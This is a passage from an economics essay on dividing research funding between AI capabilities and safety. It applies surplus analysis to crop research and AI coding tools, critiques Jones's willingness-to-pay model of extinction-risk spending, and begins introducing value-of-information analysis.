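- *n* is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.
- *e* is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1%.
- *Z* is the resulting fall in price, as a fraction of the original price.

In the example, *K* is 0.1. If *n* is 0.5 and *e* is 1, the price falls by 6.7%, buyers take 3.3% more, and the gain is $101.7 million a year, with two-thirds going to buyers and the rest to farmers. The elasticities have a large effect on how the gain is divided but very little on its size. If demand were four times as responsive, the total would rise only to $103.3 million, but the buyers' share would drop to one-third.

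The shape of the shift matters much more. The formula assumes that every producer's cost falls by the same $10. If the savings instead rise steadily from zero for the lowest-cost farmers to $10 for the highest-cost ones, the supply curve pivots rather than moving down in parallel, and the gain is only $51.7 million.

### From a yearly gain to a return on research

The formula gives the gain in one year, once everyone uses the result. To estimate the return on research, the analyst multiplies *K* by the chance of success and the adoption rate, as in the scoring index, but separately for each year. The adjusted *K* starts at zero, rises as the technology spreads, and falls when something better replaces it. The analyst then uses it to calculate each year's gain, discounts and adds up the gains, and compares the total with the cost of the research.

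The path can be long. Alston and colleagues cite an estimate that research affects American farm productivity for at least 30 years.

They call *K* the most important number in the analysis and perhaps the hardest to measure. Estimating it correctly means comparing the future with the research to the future without it, rather than to today. If a pest would otherwise cut yields by 10%, research that only keeps yields level has a large *K*. If other people's research would have raised yields anyway, *K* is smaller than the rise in yields.

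The gains from results that replace each other also can't be added together. A farmer who plants one new variety on a field can't plant a second one there. Similarly, if two companies' coding assistants would each save a programmer 8% of the cost of a task, using both probably wouldn't save 16%.

### Research on 37 commodities in Zimbabwe

In the 1990s, Zimbabwe's main public agricultural research department had roughly 125 researchers, a shrinking budget and instructions to do more for small farms. Mutangadura and Norton (1999), in *Agricultural research priority setting under multiple objectives*, used economic surplus to help the department choose between programmes. They interviewed 90 scientists, extension officers, farmers' representatives and others in three rounds, showing later groups the earlier answers so they could correct any that seemed too optimistic or pessimistic. Interviewees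 estimated yields, costs, adoption and the chance of success with no funding, current funding and 50% more funding. Mutangadura and Norton combined these estimates with prices, quantities and elasticities to calculate the value of 15 years of benefits.

| Commodity | Current funding (millions of Zimbabwe dollars) | Added by 50% more funding |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 603.7 | 259.1 |
| Cotton | 147.0 | 66.9 |
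| Groundnuts | 95.4 | 43.0 |
| Beef | 79.6 | 37.0 |
| Wheat | 63.3 | 24.3 |

The right-hand column makes the study much more useful than a simple ranking. It shows that expanding the maize programme by 50% would bring larger gains than the entire current cotton programme. Totals still favour big crops, so Mutangadura and Norton used the figures in a second model to find the best set of programmes for a fixed budget.

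For maize, the extra money would achieve about 86% as much per dollar as the existing money. This is a fairly small drop, but the estimate depends on scientists' guesses about budgets they had never had.

In the second model, giving a very large weight to benefits for small farms reduced the total gain by only about 4% at the current budget, partly because research on small farmers' maize already ranked near the top. With half the budget, the reduction was 12%. Programmes that private firms were running or expected to run were left out, and people were asked what public research would add to private work.

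### AI-assisted programming in the United States

Programming is a good test case for capabilities research because researchers have estimated both the size of the market and AI's effect on it. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States spends $400–600 billion a year on wages for coding. They also trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) that American users contributed. By comparing the same people at different levels of AI use, they estimated that 30% use raised the number of code changes people submitted by 2.4%.

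Other studies found larger effects. Daniotti and colleagues averaged one field experiment and two natural experiments to get an 8.2% rise in output, and three experiments on speed to get a saving of about 16%. The next table applies the surplus formula to all three figures, using $500 billion for *P* × *Q* and assuming both elasticities are 1. If a programmer produces 8.2% more for the same pay, the cost per unit of output falls by 1 − 1/1.082, so *K* is 7.6%.

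| Evidence | *K* | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same programmers at different levels of AI use | 2.3% | $12 billion |
| Output in one field experiment and two natural experiments | 7.6% | $39 billion |
| Speed in three experiments | 16% | $83 billion |

The middle figure is a reasonable choice. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not ideal for establishing cause and effect, and that errors in recognising AI-written code probably bias their estimate downwards. Speed gains on a set task, however, may not carry over to a whole job. All three figures are for tools from 2024 or earlier, so they probably understate the effect of current tools.

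These estimates could also overstate the gain for the period they cover. In the GitHub data, AI wrote 41% of the code from the newest users and 28% from the most experienced. If the least efficient programmers save the most, the supply curve pivots and the true gain could be as little as half the figure in the table.

The cost of the research is harder to estimate. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of that paid for the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other work, so an analyst who counted only final training would overstate the return about tenfold. Suppose that all the research behind the 2024 tools cost $20 billion, including researchers' pay and work done in earlier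 years and at other companies.

A funder deciding on that $20 billion in advance might assume that the research has an 80% chance of success, that the tools can spread to at most 80% of American programming, and that something better replaces them after year 8. At a 2% discount rate, the return then depends on when people start using the tools and how fast their use spreads.

| First year of use | Adoption rises by | Present value of gains | Return per research dollar |
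|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 20 points a year | $122 billion | $6.10 |
| Year 2 | 10 points a year | $77 billion | $3.80 |
| Year 5 | 20 points a year | $54 billion | $2.70 |
| Year 5 | 10 points a year | $27 billion | $1.30 |

In the first row, the expected gain is $6 billion in year 2 and reaches $25 billion a year from year 5. Starting three years later removes more than half the return, mainly because the tools have fewer years of use before they go out of date. Discounting has little effect. Delay is therefore much more expensive than it is for a crop variety that lasts for decades.

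Adoption of AI in general looks more like the slower rows. About 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) describes a "J-curve", in which adopting firms first spend on training, software and reorganising their work, so measured productivity dips before it rises. A full calculation would subtract those costs from the early gains.

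The estimate leaves out every use of AI except programming and every country except the United States, so the true return on the research was probably higher. But $6.10 is an average over the $20 billion, and a funder dividing a budget needs to know the return on the next dollar. The two could differ widely by now because costs have risen so quickly. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If half of that is for research, its research computing will cost five times what it did in 2024, and the benefits would have to grow fivefold to keep the average return the same.

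### Gains across the whole economy

Economists extend the same reasoning to the whole economy with Hulten's theorem, under which a small productivity gain in one activity raises the economy's productivity by that gain multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu used the theorem to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 0.66% over ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that, in his analysis, firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and most evidence of savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI.

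*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain about thirty times as high, at about 20% over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do (19.9%) by the projected productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%).

This calculation applies the theorem to too large a change. If workers produce 175% more per hour, the labour cost of a task falls by 64% (1 − 1/2.75), not 175%. Multiplying 19.9% by 64% and 57% gives a cost saving of 7.2%, which raises productivity by about 7.8% if people keep doing the same mix of tasks. The gain is larger if the economy shifts towards the tasks that became cheaper. This shift hardly matters when the cost of a crop falls by 10%, but when a cost falls by 64%, it can matter as much as the saving.

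*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, an OECD working paper, falls in between. It projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain. Its three scenarios assume slow, medium and fast adoption, according to a policy brief of the same name from SUERF, a European network of economists.

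These figures can replace the 1% yearly gain assumed earlier for the parity rule. For simplicity, the next table assumes that each productivity gain produces an equally large, permanent gain in consumption, and that each year's gain comes from that year's research. The risk is still 0.1% a year and the discount rate is still 2%.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Safety's parity share |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07% | At least 84% |
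| OECD paper, lowest | 0.4% | 47% |
| *Scaling Laws*, using the cost saving | 0.75% | 32% |
| OECD paper, highest | 1.3% | 22% |
| *Scaling Laws*, as published | 1.8% | 16% |

So someone who expects AI to bring little economic gain, but accepts the 1% chance of extinction, should want most of the budget to go to safety. These two beliefs may conflict, because an AI system powerful enough to cause extinction could probably also transform the economy.

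Acemoglu's estimate is the most dated of these. An updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an October 2026 interview in which he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected but maintained that firms were still slow to adopt them in production.

### Subtracting the harm

The gains described so far go to buyers and sellers, but production can also harm other people. Alston and colleagues discuss pollution from farming and recommend estimating each group's gain or loss separately before adding them up. The amount of harm research can add before its net effect is negative depends on whether it expands a harmful activity or makes each unit of it more harmful.

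In the crop example, research raised output by about 333,000 tonnes and produced a gain of $101.7 million. If each tonne causes the same pollution as before, only the extra tonnes add harm, and the pollution would have to cost $305 a tonne, three times the crop's price, to cancel the gain. But if the new method makes every tonne more polluting, the added harm applies to all 10.3 million tonnes, and it would cancel the gain at $9.84 a tonne, almost exactly the $10 the farmers saved.

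Advances in AI can increase harm in two ways. Cheaper chatbots could lead to more spam of a familiar kind, while a more capable model could make each misuse more dangerous. Alston and colleagues also consider research that, like much safety research, reduces the harm without lowering anyone's costs. Such research benefits society but not producers.

For the programming tools, let *h* be the expected harm to others for each dollar of economic gain. The social return falls to zero when the gains, less the harm, only just cover the cost of the research:

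*h* = 1 − (research cost/present value of gains).

In the fastest case in the timing table, the research is worthwhile as long as each dollar of gain comes with less than 84 cents of harm (1 − 20/122). In the slowest case, the limit is 26 cents.

A small increase in the risk of catastrophe would cancel the net gains from the research. In the fastest case, the gains exceed the research cost by $102 billion. At $10 million a life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, and $102 billion is about 0.003% of that. If the research raised the ten-year chance of extinction from 1% to just over 1.003%, a change too small for anyone to measure, its social return would be negative.

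The limit is higher for all capabilities research together because the gains are much larger. If a permanent 1% gain is worth half a year's consumption and a life is worth 180 years' consumption, as assumed earlier, the gains and harm balance when a year of research adds 0.28 percentage points to the chance of extinction. That year's research would therefore be worthwhile even if it caused all of the 0.1% yearly risk. With Acemoglu's figure for the economic gain, the limit drops to about 0.02 points, and research that caused all of the yearly risk would do more harm than good.

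### Large changes, missing markets and missing prices

The surplus formula works best for a modest change in one existing market. It starts from *P* × *Q*, so it assigns zero value to research that creates a product nobody could buy before, such as a cure for an untreatable disease. An analyst can instead estimate what people would pay for the new product, but has no past sales to check the estimate against.

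Capable AI would also change many markets at once. Cheaper programming lowers the cost of banking software, shifts programmers into other jobs and changes wages there, so adding up gains one market at a time can miss some effects and count others twice. Sectors that improve slowly may also limit overall growth. If software becomes almost free but construction doesn't improve, construction takes up a growing share of spending and overall growth slows. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, find that this slowdown, known as the Baumol effect, stays small if buyers switch readily between sectors or if workers and capital can move freely. Neither condition is certain to hold if the change is fast.

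*Comparing modeling approaches for assessing priorities in international agricultural research* (Petsakos, Hareau and colleagues, 2018) used two models to estimate the benefits of new potato technologies. The usual surplus model looks at one crop in one country at a time, while the other model covers world markets for many crops over many years. The ranking of the technologies depended on the data describing each one and did not change with the scenario for the future, but the size of the net benefits did. Analyses that ignored countries outside the research programme greatly overestimated those benefits. One likely reason is that higher yields in some countries lower the world price, which hurts farmers elsewhere who don't have the new varieties.

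That is encouraging for a manager choosing between potato projects, who mainly needs to rank them. An AI company choosing between two capabilities projects could perhaps use a simple surplus model for the same reason. Dividing money between capabilities and safety is harder, because the funder has to compare the size of an economic gain with the value of a lower risk, and the simple model got the size of the gains wrong.

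Most of the benefit of safety research has no market price. Surplus analysis can count some of it, since a company can charge more for an assistant that makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But no one sells a lower chance of extinction, so there is no price or quantity to put into the formula, and the funder has to work out its value from what people would give up to be safer.

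## Spending to reduce catastrophic risk: the willingness-to-pay method

The willingness-to-pay method gives an amount to spend on safety, whereas the parity rule and most scoring exercises only divide an existing budget. To get a safety share, a funder therefore has to convert that amount, and how they convert it can affect the share as much as the choice of method.

### The value of a statistical life

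Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the sum of many small trades of money against risk, not an amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that government agencies estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death either by asking them or by observing their choices. For example, people buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and employers have to pay more for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about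 $7 million to $16.5 million.

Jones uses the same $10 million value of life as the shared example, for an American of about 40. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) per person, or 5–10% of income a year if spread over 10 to 20 years. Spending that much would make sense only if it removed the whole risk, so Jones built a model that includes how much risk the money removes.

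### Giving up consumption to lower a risk

One person stands for everyone. This person has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period, extinction happens with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*,

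where *u* is the satisfaction from consumption and *β* discounts the future. At the best *x*, the satisfaction lost by giving up another dollar of consumption equals the expected gain from a better chance of survival. Writing *s* for the fraction of income spent on reducing the risk, Jones rearranges this condition into

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

- *η* is the elasticity of the risk to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
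- *δ* is the risk that remains at that level of spending.
- *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, as a multiple of consumption.

Jones then assumes an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, all meant to be low numbers. Multiplying them gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

The 180 draws on decades of research on wages and safety, and the 1% on at least some surveys, but the 0.01 is a guess. An elasticity of 0.001 would be just as easy to defend and would give 0.18%. The economist Danial Lashkari put two question marks beside the 0.01 when discussing the paper at a conference (Lashkari, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*).

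### The risk function and its results

The elasticity can change as spending grows, so the full model replaces it with a curve:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*ax*).

Here *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the largest fraction of it that spending could remove, and *a* sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, *δ*₀ is 1% and *φ* is one-half. To set *a*, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. A year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's to 0.625%.

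Jones assumes that the risk arrives after ten years and that society spends the same fraction of its income in each of those years. Someone who is 40 today will then have 30 years left to live instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of life by a quarter. He also discounts it by 1% a year, which brings it to 122 years of consumption. The next table gives the best yearly spending for the baseline and for variations that each change one assumption.

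| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk from 0% to 2% and a fraction of that risk, from none to all, that spending could remove. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, so it rarely fell in between. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations in which the best spending was zero fell to 12.8%.

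### When the best amount is zero

On this curve the first dollar removes the most risk. If even the first dollar costs more than it gains, the best amount is zero. That happens when

*a* × *φ* × *δ*₀ × *v* < 1.

In the baseline, *a* is 6.93 and the product is 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122, or 4.2. If only one assumption changes, spending falls to zero when the risk is below 0.24%, when money can remove less than 12% of it, or when a year's GDP would remove less than 15% of the removable part. A fivefold cut to any of the three is enough to bring spending to zero. The simulations give zero spending when they draw values like these, especially a low risk combined with ineffective spending.

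The results also depend on the shape of the curve relating spending to risk. If the elasticity stayed at 0.01 however little society spent, the first dollars would be enormously productive, and spending nothing would never be best. Nobody has observed the curve's actual shape.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The calibration mixes two units, which makes all of these results too high. The effectiveness term counts ten years of spending, but the model measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption and weighs it against only one year of lost consumption.

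Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk in the baseline. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000, so nobody should pay $85,000 for it. The supposed best policy also costs more than it is worth. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth 0.33% × 122, or about 0.4 years of income.

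Expressing the value of life in ten-year units, as the spending is, reduces 122 to 12.2. The product in the zero condition then falls from 4.2 to 0.42, so the first dollar returns only 42 cents and the best baseline spending is zero. The rough lower bound also falls, to 1.8% of one year's income, or 0.18% a year for ten years. Jones kept the same calibration in slides from August 2025.

After this correction, Jones's figures hold for risks ten times as high, because dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, a 10% risk 15.8%, and a 20% risk 23.2%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4% and reaches 1% of GDP at about 2.6%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The corrected model therefore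 still supports very large spending for someone who accepts the typical surveyed researcher's estimate, but not for someone who starts from 1% and accepts the other baseline assumptions.

Matching the units changes the simulation results just as much. In a rough recalculation, the best amount to spend is zero in more than four-fifths of the simulations, and in about half when the risk can be as high as 10%.

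### How much risk the money removes

No data show how much spending lowers the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the monthly chance of catastrophe. The next table shows how the best level of yearly spending, as a percentage of GDP, changes if Jones's assumption about effectiveness is too high or too low by a factor of five.

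| Ten-year risk | One-fifth as effective | Baseline | Five times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, Jones's units | 0 | 15.8 | 8.3 |
| 1%, matched units | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5%, matched units | 0 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| 20%, matched units | 14.8 | 23.2 | 10.2 |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget, because a smaller one may reduce the risk enough. But if the risk is 5% and spending is a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend falls from 8.3% of GDP to zero.

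A fivefold error is small compared with the disagreement between economists who favour more spending. Shulman and Thornley propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect this to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. $400 billion is 1.3% of one year's GDP, and under Jones's baseline it would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley therefore assume that money is more than 20 times as effective as Jones does. If they are right, even a 1% risk justifies spending about 1.5% of GDP a year in matched units.

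They defend this by imagining a thousand worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They claim only that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them, which they call a low bar. That may be true, but the claim is a judgment about plausibility, and a sceptic could put the chance at one in ten thousand with as much evidence.

Despite all this uncertainty, a funder can tell whether to spend more than now without knowing the optimum. Jones makes this point in an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school: "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." At $10 million a life, another $1 billion from Americans is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.00003 percentage points, or 3 in ten million. To do that, the spending would have to be only about two and a half times as effective as in Jones's baseline, and the next billion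 may well be more effective than the average dollar of a programme that costs trillions. The model leaves open the empirical question of what safety researchers could do with another billion.

Gan instead asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would exceed a cap on monthly risk by a factor of 57, so safety knowledge has to halve the risk 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company uses all its computing power for safety, for a total of about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months before a rival catches up. The regulator can therefore promise to meet both the cap and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's central assumption, and could not meet both if it were only a fifth as productive.

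### From a share of GDP to a share of AI research

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. Not all of it would pay for research. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, a reply to Jones, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically. In that case most of the cost would be lost output, and little would go to safety researchers. Lashkari similarly objects that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops, so spending on safety is hard to separate from a decision to slow down.

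Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the money pays for research. Safety research would then get about $78 billion a year. By the earlier estimate, capabilities research now gets $50 billion, and safety research gets another $2.6 billion if its share of the total is 5%. Safety research alone would therefore cost more than all AI research does now.

The $50 billion estimate may be too low. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of American GDP. If half of that is for capabilities research, the figure is $155 billion. The next table uses both estimates.

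| Fraction of spending that is research | Safety research per year | Safety share if capabilities gets $50 billion | Safety share if capabilities gets $155 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.1 billion | 6% | 2% |
| 10% | $31 billion | 38% | 17% |
| 25% | $78 billion | 61% | 33% |
| 50% | $155 billion | 76% | 50% |

Someone who agrees with Gans that nearly all useful spending is on slowing AI down could accept the full 1% of GDP and still want a safety share close to today's. If a quarter of that 1% goes to research, and we use the higher figure for capabilities spending, the safety share is the one-third that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

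A smaller estimate of total spending on risk reduction gives safety research a smaller share. Jones's rough bound in matched units is 0.18% of income a year, or about $34 billion if Americans pay it out of consumption. If a quarter of that, $8.5 billion, went to safety research and capabilities research got $50 billion, safety would receive about 15% of all research spending.

In these calculations, the money for safety comes from consumption, such as cars and holidays, rather than from capabilities research. Jones's model also assumes that AI keeps improving at the same rate whatever people spend on safety. A funder with a research budget fixed at $53 billion could not free up $78 billion even by stopping all capabilities work. Assuming that safety can grow only if capabilities research shrinks is therefore a serious restriction, and it is false for a government that can raise taxes. A philanthropist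 with a fixed endowment does face this limit, and would learn from the model only that the field as a whole is short of money.

Companies have some of the same freedom because they can take computing power from customers. In Gan's model of how a company divides its computing power, cutting the services customers receive by 11.5% during a period of rapid AI progress lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the reduction illustrates the trade-off and is not a forecast.

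### What governments pay to prevent extinction

The method assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the deaths of everyone alive. Judith Chevalier, another economist who discussed Jones's paper, tested whether governments behave as if they believed this (Chevalier 2025, *Existential AI risk*). She used asteroids as the test case. They can also kill everyone, and a country can't deflect one without protecting people in other countries too.

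Chevalier estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on asteroid defence and halved the risk of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years, lowering that risk by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,100 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million. If Jones's baseline used $0.75 million instead, it would give zero spending, even before any correction of the units.

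The low figure may not reflect what people want. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA, the US space agency, should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, so politicians feel little pressure to spend more. If so, asteroid budgets would be a good guide to how much a government will spend on AI risk, but not to how much people value survival.

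Chevalier also doubts that one country's willingness to pay translates into action. Hardly any country outside the United States and Europe spends money on asteroid defence, because everyone benefits when someone else pays. The problem is harder with AI, because a country that holds back also gives up income. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar problem among companies. In the model, once the market is large enough, companies race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

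There is also a theoretical reason to value humanity's survival at more than the sum of individual lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that when people die one at a time, others can replace them by having children, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. Evolution may therefore have made people more willing to risk their own lives than a species should be to risk extinction. If so, a value of life estimated from wages in dangerous jobs is too low to use for extinction risk.

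### Whether future generations have to count

Jones's main results give no weight to people not yet born, and Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave them out too. They argue that if the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies. Voters would reject such a policy. A standard cost-benefit test avoids this problem because it counts only what citizens would willingly pay, and Shulman and Thornley say their package passes it comfortably.

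The calculation goes like this:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
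5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, against a cost of $400 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. The package would fail the test if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, so "comfortably" overstates the margin. But several assumptions are conservative, including the discount rate and the low value of life. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred figures, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

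Only a small part of this package concerns AI. AI safety and governance together get up to $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year. By the earlier estimates, the world already spends about that much on safety. Shulman and Thornley priced specific actions a government could take, whereas Jones calculated how much it would be worth spending if useful projects never ran out. This explains how people who value lives in the same way can recommend such different amounts.

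Whether large spending is justified without counting future generations depends on how effectively it reduces risk. In Jones's model, including one future generation of the same size as the present one triples the value at stake, because its members have their whole lives ahead of them. With matched units, a 1% risk and baseline effectiveness, this raises optimal spending from zero to 2.7% of GDP. With Shulman and Thornley's effectiveness figure, the benefit to people alive today is enough to justify large spending.

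### Accepting risk for the sake of growth

Jones's spending model takes AI progress as given. His earlier *The AI Dilemma* (2024) examines how much risk is worth accepting to get that progress. In its simplest version, society can switch on an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone, and can switch it off later. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a summary for non-economists, gives the rule that society should leave the AI on until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

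A year of life is now worth about six times yearly consumption. If AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop developing it when that multiple reaches ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the multiple reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, with a risk aversion of 2 instead of the logarithm's 1, consumption has to rise only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

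Jones also considers a single gamble on permanent 10% growth. People with logarithmic satisfaction would again accept a 33% risk, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even very cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, because to them dying of cancer is as bad as being killed by AI. So a capabilities researcher can make a much stronger case with cures than with cheaper goods.

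The extension adds a six-month pause for safety work that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of its cases, the pause makes people worse off because it delays 30% growth. It helps only when satisfaction levels off slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. Safety research that runs alongside development would avoid this delay.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a more cautious conclusion from similar mathematics. Growiec and Prettner prefer to assume that satisfaction has a ceiling. With a risk aversion of 2, satisfaction is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive. Someone with ten times the minimum is at 0.9, and unlimited wealth would add only 0.1. That person would refuse to gamble on unlimited wealth if the chance of immediate death were more than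 10%. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might give up AI that can do all human work if some of the risk could not be removed. Without a ceiling, the planner may take the gamble but would still pay a lot to make it safer.

These comparisons assume that a world without new AI is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption. If existing technology carries a risk every year, standing still lets that risk accumulate, and faster development can lower the total by bringing solutions sooner. Faster development also makes people richer, and richer people pay more for safety. Suppose that today's technology carries a 0.1% yearly risk, and that a discovery 20 years away would end it. Doubling the pace would bring the discovery in 10 years and cut the accumulated risk from about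 2% to 1%, provided the faster pace brought no new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may be high.

This isn't an argument for a smaller safety share. As Gan points out, their model treats technology as a single thing that speeds up or slows down, whereas a research funder can choose which kinds of technology to advance. Funding safety could bring the protective discovery sooner without speeding up the dangerous ones.

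Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a society that learns over time how dangerous a technology is. Jones, summarising their work, explains that it can be best to delay adoption when the damage would be irreversible. A company that waits a year loses a year of profits, but it can't undo the release of a catastrophic system. The case for waiting is strongest when the delay is likely to reveal something that would change the decision.

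## Valuing safety research by the decisions it could change

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much it is worth to learn something before making a decision. A study is worth the expected gain from choosing better afterwards, and a funder should pay no more than that for it. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, has promoted the method since the early 2000s, but research funders have been much slower to adopt it, according to Minelli and Baio (2015) in *Value of Information*. They point out that a funder who ranks diseases by burden can find neglected areas but can't tell which studies to run in them.

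### How health funders price a study

In *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) describe a health programme that costs $450,000. Spent elsewhere, the same money would avert 1,500 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), at $300 each. The programme is expected to avert about 1,868, a net gain of 368, so a health ministry should fund it. But that forecast relies on a best guess that 10% of patients respond to the treatment. If the true figure is below about 7%, the programme averts fewer than 1,500 DALYs and the ministry should spend the money elsewhere. Woods and colleagues call the 7% a trigger value.

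Suppose researchers could find out the response rate before the ministry decides. The ministry would change its decision, and so avoid a mistake, only if the rate were below 7%. Weighting the loss from each possible mistake by its probability gives an expected gain of 59 DALYs, so the study is worth at most $17,800. If the rate could not plausibly fall below 7%, the study would be worth nothing, however uncertain the exact rate was.

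The 59 DALYs assume that the study would reveal the response rate exactly. Economists call this gain the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and no study of the question can be worth more:

EVPI = E[max *B*(*d*, *θ*)] − max E[*B*(*d*, *θ*)].

Here *B* is the benefit of making decision *d* when the unknown fact is *θ*, "max" means taking the best decision, and E is the average over the possible values of *θ*. The left-hand term is the average benefit if the decision-maker learns *θ* before choosing, and the right-hand term is the benefit of the best choice made without knowing *θ*.

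A real study has a limited number of participants, and its result can differ from the truth. The expected value of sample information is the expected gain from seeing that result before choosing, compared with choosing without it.

### Nine cancer trials

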